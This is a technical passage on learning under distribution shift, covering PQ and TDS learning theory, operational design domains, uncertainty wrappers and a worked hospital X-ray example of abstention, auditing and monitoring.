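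The learner needs the unlabelled inputs because an opponent who finds a single error can submit that input repeatedly, and any rule fixed in advance that accepted it once will accept it every time. A learner that sees the inputs together can detect the cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might each have looked ordinary but were suspicious as a group. A second version of their theorem covers a batch chosen by an opponent who knows $h$ and the algorithm. In small experiments on handwritten letters, a simple variant kept high accuracy by refusing mostly the opponent's letters or, when the training data contained only lower-case letters, mostly capitals. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a new data set has shifted in a harmful way.

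Without distribution shift, the error shrinks roughly like $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some families can't do better than about $\sqrt{d/n}$ under shift, so halving the bound takes about four times the data instead of twice. Noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best function in the family errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can guarantee rates of error and refusal below $\sqrt{\eta}$, up to a constant factor. For $\eta = 1\%$, $\sqrt{\eta}$ is 10%.

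Refusals can also be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data underrepresent some people, as with commercial face classifiers that often failed on dark-skinned faces. A learner could satisfy the theorem by refusing to serve those people.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) instead assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal, as Chow's rule does, so the learner doesn't have to identify which distribution an input came from.

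The main obstacle is computation. Steps 1 and 2 of Rejectron require finding the function with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. Even for some simple families of functions, no efficient method can do this unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that PQ learning is exactly as hard as *reliable learning*, in which a learner may answer "don't know" but must almost never be wrong when it does answer. Even for rules like "fever and cough and no rash", an efficient method would also make it possible to efficiently learn any combination of such rules joined by "or" (a DNF formula), a problem that has been open for decades.

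### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Efficient algorithms exist for a less demanding task. In *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced, the learner sees the same two samples but accepts or rejects $Q$ as a whole. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

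- *Soundness*: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $Q$.
- *Completeness*: if $Q$ has the same distribution of inputs as $P$, it accepts.

A learner that always rejected would be sound but not complete.

One general algorithm compares *moments*, the averages of products of features. The learner computes all moments of up to $k$ features for the inputs from $Q$ and rejects if any differs much from its value under $P$. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data and predicts labels from the polynomial's sign.

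This works for functions that fit between two such polynomials, with $p_{\text{down}}(x) \leq f(x) \leq p_{\text{up}}(x)$ at every $x$ and a small average gap under $P$. The average gap depends only on moments, so if the moments of $P$ and $Q$ match, the gap is also small under $Q$ and the polynomials still bound $f$ closely there. Klivans and colleagues needed the stricter condition that the average *squared* gap is small.

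They assume a simple training distribution but nothing about $Q$. In the running times below, $d$ is now the number of features and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

| Family of functions | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Any standardised log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces, no label noise | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
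| All halfspaces, with label noise | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no features | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Intersections of $\ell$ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no features | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform yes-or-no features | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

Theorists call these algorithms efficient because their running time is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. But an $\varepsilon$ of 10% makes $1/\varepsilon^2$ equal to 100, and nobody can run an algorithm that takes $d^{100}$ steps. Even four-feature moments are a problem for images, because the digit classifier's 784 pixels have about 16 billion of them.

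For some families, no efficient TDS learner can exist. *Monotone* functions of yes-or-no features never change from yes to no when a feature switches on. Learning them to a fixed error ordinarily takes $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, but any TDS learner needs at least $2^{cd}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. The same gap exists for convex sets.

With label noise, the soundness condition weakens to allow an error of order $\lambda + \varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the lowest total error on $P$ and $Q$ of any single function in the family, as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) notes that the dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable without labels from $Q$. Certification therefore doesn't protect a hospital from a change in the definition of sepsis.

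### Results since 2025

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks that predict a quantity. The learner builds a set of features from both samples and accepts only if the features vary in nearly the same way in each. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped units, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the labels and $1/\varepsilon$. This requires bounded training inputs whose tails are not too heavy, and limits on the network's parameters. For general networks, the time grows exponentially with the number of units in the first layer, so the result doesn't apply to networks like ResNet-50.

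Refusing individual inputs seems harder than rejecting a batch. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the two are equally hard if the algorithm has to work for every training distribution. Their proof turns a TDS learner into a PQ learner:

1. If the TDS learner accepts $Q$, use its classifier everywhere.
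2. If it rejects, it has managed to tell $m$ inputs from $Q$ apart from $m$ inputs from $P$. Replace the inputs from $P$ with inputs from $Q$ one at a time. At least one replacement must noticeably change the chance of rejection, so the learner can tell single inputs apart slightly better than chance.
3. Use this weak test to divide the inputs into regions, and run the learner again inside each one.
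4. Continue until the learner accepts in a region or nearly all the inputs there come from one distribution. Refuse the regions that contain almost only inputs from $Q$.

The hardness of PQ learning therefore carries over to TDS learning, even for halfspaces. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that makes no assumptions about the training distribution would solve the open problem about DNF formulas.

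Klivans and colleagues also found a way around this. Suppose the learner can ask for the label of any input it chooses before it sees the inputs from $Q$. For a halfspace through the origin, the correct answer is the sign of $w \cdot x$ for some unknown vector $w$ of length 1. The learner can use such questions to find an estimate $\hat w$ within a distance $\gamma/3$ of $w$. For inputs scaled to length 1, $\hat w \cdot x$ and $w \cdot x$ then differ by at most $\gamma/3$. If the learner answers only when

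$$|\hat w \cdot x| \geq \tfrac{2}{3}\gamma,$$

every answer has the right sign. This is a reliable domain in explicit form, and a computer can check whether an input belongs to it. The algorithm then transforms the remaining training inputs to move more of them away from the boundary, and repeats the procedure until it would refuse only a small share of $P$. Of course, the guarantee depends on the truth being a halfspace.

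*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) had already given efficient PQ learners for simple training distributions, but those learners required the stricter squared gap. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues need only the ordinary average gap in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026). They fit a classifier $\hat f$ and group the inputs by the label it gives them. Within each group, they look for a polynomial that is large on many inputs from $Q$ but few from $P$. They refuse the inputs on which the polynomial is large and search again.

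This gives the first PQ learner for DNF formulas that runs in time $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ when the training inputs are uniform yes-or-no features, where $s$ is the formula's size. The previous best was $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$. The new bound is a large improvement for very long formulas but may not help with shorter ones, since at $s = 1{,}000$, $\log^2 s$ is about 48 and $\sqrt s$ is about 32.

Their bound also shows what refusals buy when there is noise. Let $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_Q$ be the errors on $P$ and $Q$ of the function that does best on both together, and let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest error on $P$ in the family. If the learner may refuse a share $\eta$ of inputs from $P$, then

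$$\Pr_Q(\text{answers wrongly}) \leq \lambda_Q + \frac{\lambda_P + \text{opt}}{\eta} + \varepsilon.$$

If all three errors are 1%, refusing 20% of ordinary inputs gives a bound of 11% plus $\varepsilon$. Refusing only 5% gives 41%.

The completeness condition only requires a TDS learner to accept when the input distributions are identical, so the learner may reject $Q$ over a harmless difference. A *tolerant* learner must also accept when the distributions are close in total variation distance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the same method to show that the ordinary average gap is enough for tolerant learning too.

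Decisions made in sequence need more data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers a learner that imitates an expert over $H$ steps in an environment that may have changed. Applying Rejectron separately at each step requires a number of demonstrations that grows like $H^2$, because the errors add up across steps.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that the standard TDS guarantee with noise is weak even when nothing has changed. It allows an error of $\lambda + \text{opt} + \varepsilon$. Without shift, $\lambda$ is twice $\text{opt}$, so if the best function errs 5% of the time, a certified one may err 15% of the time. He proposes to control a different quantity,

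$$M(h) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \Pr_Q\big(h(x) \neq f(x)\big) - \Pr_P\big(y \neq f(x)\big) \Big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the family. Estimating it requires no labels from $Q$. For any $f$ in the family, the first step of Ben-David and colleagues' proof and the definition of $M(h)$ give

$$R_Q(h) \leq \Pr_Q(h \neq f) + R_Q(f) \leq M(h) + R_P(f) + R_Q(f).$$

Choosing the $f$ with the lowest total error gives $R_Q(h) \leq M(h) + \lambda$. If the learner makes $M(h)$ at most $\varepsilon$, the extra $\text{opt}$ disappears and the 15% becomes 10%. Without shift, another efficient procedure that uses such a learner as a subroutine achieves 5% plus $\varepsilon$. The stronger guarantee requires more computation. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, Stavropoulos proves that a broad class of algorithms needs at least $d^{c/\varepsilon}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$.

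### What each guarantee concerns

The table lists the main assumptions and what each guarantee is about.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Calibration examples and new input are exchangeable | Average over inputs |
| Jackknife+ | Exchangeable examples; the fitting ignores their order | Average over inputs, at $1-2\alpha$ |
| Jackknife for a stable method | i.i.d. examples, stable predictions, bounded errors, large sample | Average over inputs, for the training data in hand |
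| Separate calibration by group | Exchangeable examples within each group; the input shows who belongs | Each listed group |
| Conformal prediction for a class of shifts | i.i.d. examples; the shift is in the chosen class | Average under each shift in the class |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Known density ratio; unchanged relation between inputs and answers | Average over the new distribution |
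| Online adjustment | The correct answer arrives after each prediction | Average over time |
| PQ learning | The truth is (nearly) in a known family; unlabelled inputs from $Q$ | Average over $Q$, counting refusals as no error |
| Rejectron against an opponent | The truth is in a known family; all the inputs arrive together | The batch |
| TDS learning | Simple training distribution; one function in the family does well on $P$ and $Q$ | Average over $Q$, if the learner accepts the batch |
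| Margin rule for halfspaces | The truth is a halfspace; the learner can request labels | Each single input that it answers |

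## Combining a written domain, an input check and a confidence figure

A hospital that uses a learned function can write down which inputs the function is for, compare each new input with the training data, and have the function abstain when its confidence is low. It can then audit a random sample of the remaining answers to estimate how often they are wrong. Each of these safeguards can catch problems that the others miss, but they can also share weaknesses, so the hospital has to test them together.

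### Operational design domains

Safety engineers describe a system's intended domain with an operational design domain, which lists conditions that someone can check without inspecting the model's internals. These can include weather, location, time of day, and features of the traffic or road, according to the definition in SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation (quoted in Ryan and McDermid, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*). For example, a driver-assistance system might be meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather.

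*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the conditions into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, such as air temperature or the brightness of a camera image. Operational parameters describe the aircraft, such as its altitude and speed. System health parameters determine whether the function must keep working after a sensor or another part has failed. Each parameter has a permitted range, but the domain may exclude some combinations, such as a take-off at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high.

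They use the flight envelope to show how such a list relates to training data. The envelope specifies the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound). In their example, a learned component handles take-offs at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds up to Mach 0.4. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The surrounding software must prevent inputs with lower altitudes from reaching the model.

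The list can be wrong in several ways. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a range check would reject legitimate flights. The rejections reveal the mistake, and the engineers can then collect data up to Mach 0.5 and raise the limit. If a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, the mistake is harder to notice because the false value passes the range check.

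The hardest case is a missing parameter. An aircraft flying at 120 metres per second is at Mach 0.36 when the air is at 0 °C but Mach 0.34 when it is at 40 °C. If all the training flights were in cold air and the list omits temperature, a flight on a hot day passes every check. Monitoring may never detect such inputs, since engineers who knew how to detect them would have added the parameter to the list. The model's output sometimes reveals the problem by falling outside its plausible range.

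### Written conditions and pixel arrays

Altitude and Mach number are inputs to the take-off model, so a range check can restrict them directly. "Daylight, dry, motorway", however, describes a scene that an enormous number of pixel arrays match. Ryan and McDermid object that a description in human terms doesn't determine where a learned component works, because the component receives only arrays of numbers. They show a picture of street art on a building, which an object detector labelled as a bus. A limit on weather or road type would not have excluded this picture. Fog is difficult for human drivers but may not be as difficult for a network.

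*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The gap is much smaller when a few numbers determine the outcome. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) tests a network that moves a simulated robot past an obstacle. Three numbers describe each scenario: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the robot's goal position. In 100,000 random scenarios, the robot succeeded 90.35% of the time, failed harmlessly 4.18% of the time and hit the obstacle 5.47% of the time. All the collisions occurred with goals of at least 38.47 inches, on a scale from 0 to 50. A written limit of 38 inches would have excluded 24% of the scenarios, including every collision.

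They also predicted how well the network would perform under other conditions, using a form of importance weighting on 1,000 cells of scenarios. They report accurate predictions, but the method assumes that the listed variables determine the outcome. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this isn't true of images, because many different arrays fit a description such as "a tree in the rain", and the network may succeed on some and fail on others.

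Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find out where it works, then using the gaps to design safeguards. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on written conditions alone, but the conditions are still useful. A child's chest X-ray may look much like a small adult's, so a distance check on the image could accept it. A written age limit, checked against the date of birth in the patient's record, would exclude it.

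### Detecting departures from the domain

A system that should work only within its domain needs a way to detect when it has left it. The National Academies call this an operational-domain detector. Satellite positioning can show whether a car is on a motorway, but detecting fog requires a camera and usually another learned function, which makes errors of its own.

To build such a detector, they recommend collecting examples of all the ways a system could leave the domain, so that the examples "surround" the domain. The developers then train a classifier to separate inside from outside, and choose a threshold that catches essentially all departures with a tolerable number of false alarms. A separate team should specify and collect the test data, because if the developers forgot about snow when they gathered the training examples, they would probably forget it in the test as well.

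New things also appear inside the domain, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle on a sunny motorway. The National Academies therefore want every learned component to have its own novelty detector. Collecting data for one is paradoxical, because a team that has examples of a new vehicle will usually train the model on them, so the vehicle is no longer new. The team can instead hold back some kinds of object for testing, vary how many other new kinds the detector trains on, plot how the error falls, and extrapolate the curve. This assumes that the known novelties represent those still to come, which the National Academies conclude nobody can check before deployment. Developers also have few public data sets for safety-critical applications, and the National Academies ask for benchmarks for both kinds of detector.

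Standards help more with describing a domain than with finding its edge in the data. In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues listed a British specification and a draft international standard for describing the domains of automated vehicles. At the time, aviation standards had no process for developing a learned component's domain and verifying that the data cover it, though an industry committee was drafting one. Ryan and McDermid cite 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as part of a move towards rigorously defined domains. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for evidence and reasoning to support each safety claim. As with the OECD's principle for chemical models, requiring a domain is easier than specifying how to compute one.

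### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach introduced the *uncertainty wrapper* in 2019. It is software around a trained model that attaches an estimated chance of error to each answer. It distinguishes three sources of error:

- *Model fit*: the model makes some errors even on good inputs of the intended kind.
- *Input quality*: rain, darkness or a dirty lens causes additional errors. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) defines this part as the difference between the uncertainty that model fit explains and the uncertainty observed in a test situation.
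- *Scope*: someone uses the model where its makers didn't intend it to work.

The developer builds the wrapper as follows:

1. Choose factors that affect input quality, such as rainfall. They can come from sensors that the model itself doesn't use.
2. Fit a decision tree that uses these factors to divide inputs into groups with similar error rates.
3. Count the errors in each group on separate calibration data, and compute an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
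4. Build a second model that estimates the chance that an input is out of scope, for example from the vehicle's location.
5. Combine the two figures for each new input.

The result should be a justified upper bound at the chosen confidence level, according to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022). Suppose the chance of being out of scope is at most $s$ and the error rate in scope is at most $q$. If we count every out-of-scope answer as wrong, the chance of an error is at most

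$$s + (1-s)\,q.$$

With $s = 1\%$ and $q = 0.7\%$, this is about 1.7%. An expert can read the decision tree and check whether its groups make sense, which is harder with a distance in a space of 512 internal features.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested a wrapper on German traffic signs. Their data consist of 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached one sign. They added artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects, using historical weather records to make the combinations realistic. They kept each series whole when they divided the data into training, calibration and test sets.

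The network misread 7.89% of the test images. Taking a majority vote over the images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper used the weather and image factors and facts about the series, such as the share of images on which the network gave the majority answer. For 65.9% of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence.

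If that bound is correct, the remaining third of cases must have an error rate of about 15%, because the overall rate is 5.57%. The wrapper therefore separates a large group of very reliable answers from a smaller group that a car should treat with caution, which the overall error rate does not do.

They also tried simpler ways to combine the estimates for the images in a series. Multiplying the estimates was by far the most overconfident method they compared. It assumes that the errors are independent, so a 10% chance of misreading each of three images gives a 0.1% chance of misreading all three. But dirt on a sign affects every photograph of it, so the errors are not independent.

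The same dependence makes the 99.9% confidence doubtful. The wrapper's calibration data contain nearly 110,000 images, but these come from only 392 series, each reproduced with 28 versions of weather and other defects. In the extreme case where the network gets all the images of a sign right or all of them wrong, the data contain only 392 independent cases. Even with no errors, 392 cases give an upper bound of 1.75% at 99.9% confidence, not 0.72%. The wrapper showed no overconfidence on the test signs, so the bounds may well have been adequate in practice, but their stated confidence is too high if the calculation treats the images as independent.

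In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues used networks to classify cells in blood samples from 100 donors. They divided the data by donor, so the 2.3 million calibration cells came from only 33 people. For natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, the best wrapper had a Brier score of 0.0043, compared with 0.0051 for a basic one.

They then added up the estimates for individual cells to get bounds on each type's share of a sample. The bounds usually contained the true share, but in some samples they were too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest this may be because cells from the same sample aren't independent, and they consider it nearly impossible to collect enough samples to avoid the problem. Wide bounds didn't always mean the network was wrong. In one sample, its answers looked right and the manual labels looked inaccurate.

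Both evaluations left out the scope model because all the data came from the intended scope. They therefore show that the wrapper can estimate errors from model fit and input quality, but not that it can detect use outside the scope. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes statistical distances for detecting such use, with traffic signs and person detection as examples. These distances have the same weaknesses as other distance rules.

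### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Between March and May it receives 10,000 scans, which go through three checks:

1. *Written conditions.* The model is only for frontal X-rays of adults from two named types of scanner. The records show that 300 scans don't meet these conditions.
2. *Distance check.* Of the other 9,700 scans, 500 are further from the training data than a fixed cutoff.
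3. *Abstention.* Of the 9,200 scans left, 900 have a confidence below a fixed threshold.

The model answers the remaining 8,300 scans, and radiologists read the other 1,700. The written conditions come first because checking them takes almost no work. The developer should set the confidence threshold using scans that have passed the first two checks, since it will apply only to those scans.

The hospital then selects 400 of the 8,300 answers at random. Radiologists read these scans without seeing the model's answers and find that the model was wrong on two. The estimated error rate is 0.5%, but two errors could be luck. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate at which two or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%. It is about 1.6%, so at most about 130 of the 8,300 answers are wrong, with 95% confidence. The hospital can attach a statement like this to each answer:

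> This scan met the written conditions and passed the distance and confidence checks. In an audit of 400 such answers from March to May, 2 were wrong. The error rate for all such answers in that period was at most about 1.6% (95% confidence). This is an average, and the risk for an individual patient may be higher.

The last sentence is necessary because an average can hide a group with a high error rate. If 2% of the answers concern patients over 90, the audit contains only about eight of them. Even if the model was right on all eight, the upper bound on its error rate for these patients is 31%. The hospital would have to audit more of their scans to get a useful estimate.

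For the 8,300 answers from March to May, the bound requires only that the hospital chose the 400 at random and that the radiologists were right. It requires no assumption about how the scans arose, just as a probability sample of a forest map requires none about the forest. To apply the bound to answers from June, the hospital must also assume that the June scans come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

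Suppose a nearby hospital closes in June and its patients come to account for a fifth of the model's answers. They are adults, and the hospital scans them on the same equipment, so they may pass every check. If the model is wrong on 10% of their scans, its overall error rate rises to

$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.4\%.$$

The old bound of 1.6% is then too low, although each answer would still come with the same statement. The statement also no longer holds if the hospital retrains the model or changes a threshold, because the audit covered a different set of answers. The hospital should put an expiry date on the statement and repeat the audit before that date.

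### Testing before use

An audit like this can measure the arrangement only after the hospital has started using it. Before then, the developer can imitate a new hospital by holding one out. With data from five hospitals, the developer can fit the model on three, set the thresholds on the fourth and test everything on the fifth, then rotate the roles. As in nested cross-validation, data from the test hospital must not influence any earlier choice. The developer can also hold out clusters of similar inputs, or conditions such as a type of scanner or a season.

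For each test hospital, the developer should report both the share of scans rejected and the model's error rate on the rest. Suppose the checks reject 60% of scans at one hospital, and the model errs on 0.7% of the rest. The checks work there, but the model answers too few scans to be very useful. If the checks reject only 16% at another hospital and the model errs on 4% of the rest, they have accepted scans they should have rejected. Averaging the two hospitals would hide both problems. Five hospitals are also a small sample, however many scans each provides.

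Some dangerous conditions are too rare to appear in any held-out set. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends deliberately collecting data on these conditions and using a simulator to search for failures. In one runway-detection example, 57% of the cases simulated during the search were failures, compared with 0.6% in random simulation. Weighting the cases by how often they would occur in practice then gives an estimate of the overall failure rate. This requires a simulator that produces realistic inputs and a good estimate of how common each situation is.

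### Auditing the rejected inputs

An audit of accepted answers doesn't show whether the checks reject the right inputs. To find out, the hospital can have the model process the rejected scans too, without showing the answers to the doctors who treat the patients. The radiologists read these scans anyway, so this adds little work. The table continues the hypothetical example with 100 audited scans for each check.

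| Outcome | Scans | Audited | Wrong answers in audit | Estimated wrong answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded by written conditions | 300 | 100 | 6 | 18 |
| Rejected by distance check | 500 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Rejected for low confidence | 900 | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| Answered | 8,300 | 400 | 2 | 42 |

Without any checks, the model would have given about 245 wrong answers. The checks prevent about 203 of these, or 83%. Abstention prevents most of them and rejects five scans for each error it prevents, while the distance check rejects 100.

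These figures aren't enough to justify loosening the distance check. They come from three ordinary months, and the check is meant to catch kinds of input that were rare or absent in those months. The check's results on held-out hospitals and scanners are better evidence for this decision.

### Monitoring in use

Checking the correct answers takes time, but the hospital can count rejections every day. Dietterich suggests using counts of detected anomalies and near misses as early warnings of new kinds of failure. In a hospital, a near miss could be a wrong answer that a doctor corrects before it affects treatment.

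The hospital should monitor each check separately. With 200 scans a day, the three checks together reject about 34, with a standard deviation of about five if the scans are independent. The distance check accounts for about ten of these, with a standard deviation of about three. If it rejects 20 scans one day, that is a clear warning sign, but the total rises only to 44, which is less than two standard deviations above its usual level and could easily go unnoticed.

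A sudden fall in rejections can also be a warning, since a software update may have switched off one of the checks. A steady rate is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the hospital adopts a new definition of pneumonia, some of the model's answers will become wrong, but the scans will look the same as before and the rejection rate won't change, so only a new audit would reveal the errors.

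When monitoring reveals a new kind of input, the National Academies recommend collecting examples of it and retraining the system on them. The developer then has to set the thresholds again, and the hospital needs a new audit before it can state an error rate for the system's answers.

### Common failures

If a developer tunes the thresholds on the test cases, the measured error rate will be too low. The first audit after deployment can expose this. If the error rate among answers was 0.5% in testing and the audit finds 12 errors in 400 answers, or 3%, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A change in the inputs could also raise the error rate, so the hospital should also test the arrangement on scans from the original sites that were not used for training or tuning.

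Checks can also fail on the same inputs as the model, especially if they use its internal features. Suppose the distance check and the confidence check each miss 10% of the inputs on which the model errs. If their misses are independent, 1% of these inputs pass both checks, but if they miss the same inputs, 10% do.

In an audit, shared blind spots show up as wrong answers with ordinary distances and high confidence. The remedy is to base one check on information the model doesn't use, such as the patient's record or features from a different network. For faulty data, such as the altitude with the scaling error, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs.

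Users may also ignore a warning that appears often and is usually wrong, as warnings tend to be when bad inputs are rare. Suppose the hospital shows the model's answer for every scan, with a warning on those that fail a check. If doctors dismiss nearly every warning within seconds, they probably aren't reading the scans again. The hospital can test this by comparing how often they accept right and wrong answers that carry a warning. If the two rates are about the same, the warnings aren't helping doctors catch errors. Withholding the answer is safer, because a doctor then has to read the scan, but the hospital needs enough radiologists to read 1,700 of every 10,000 scans.
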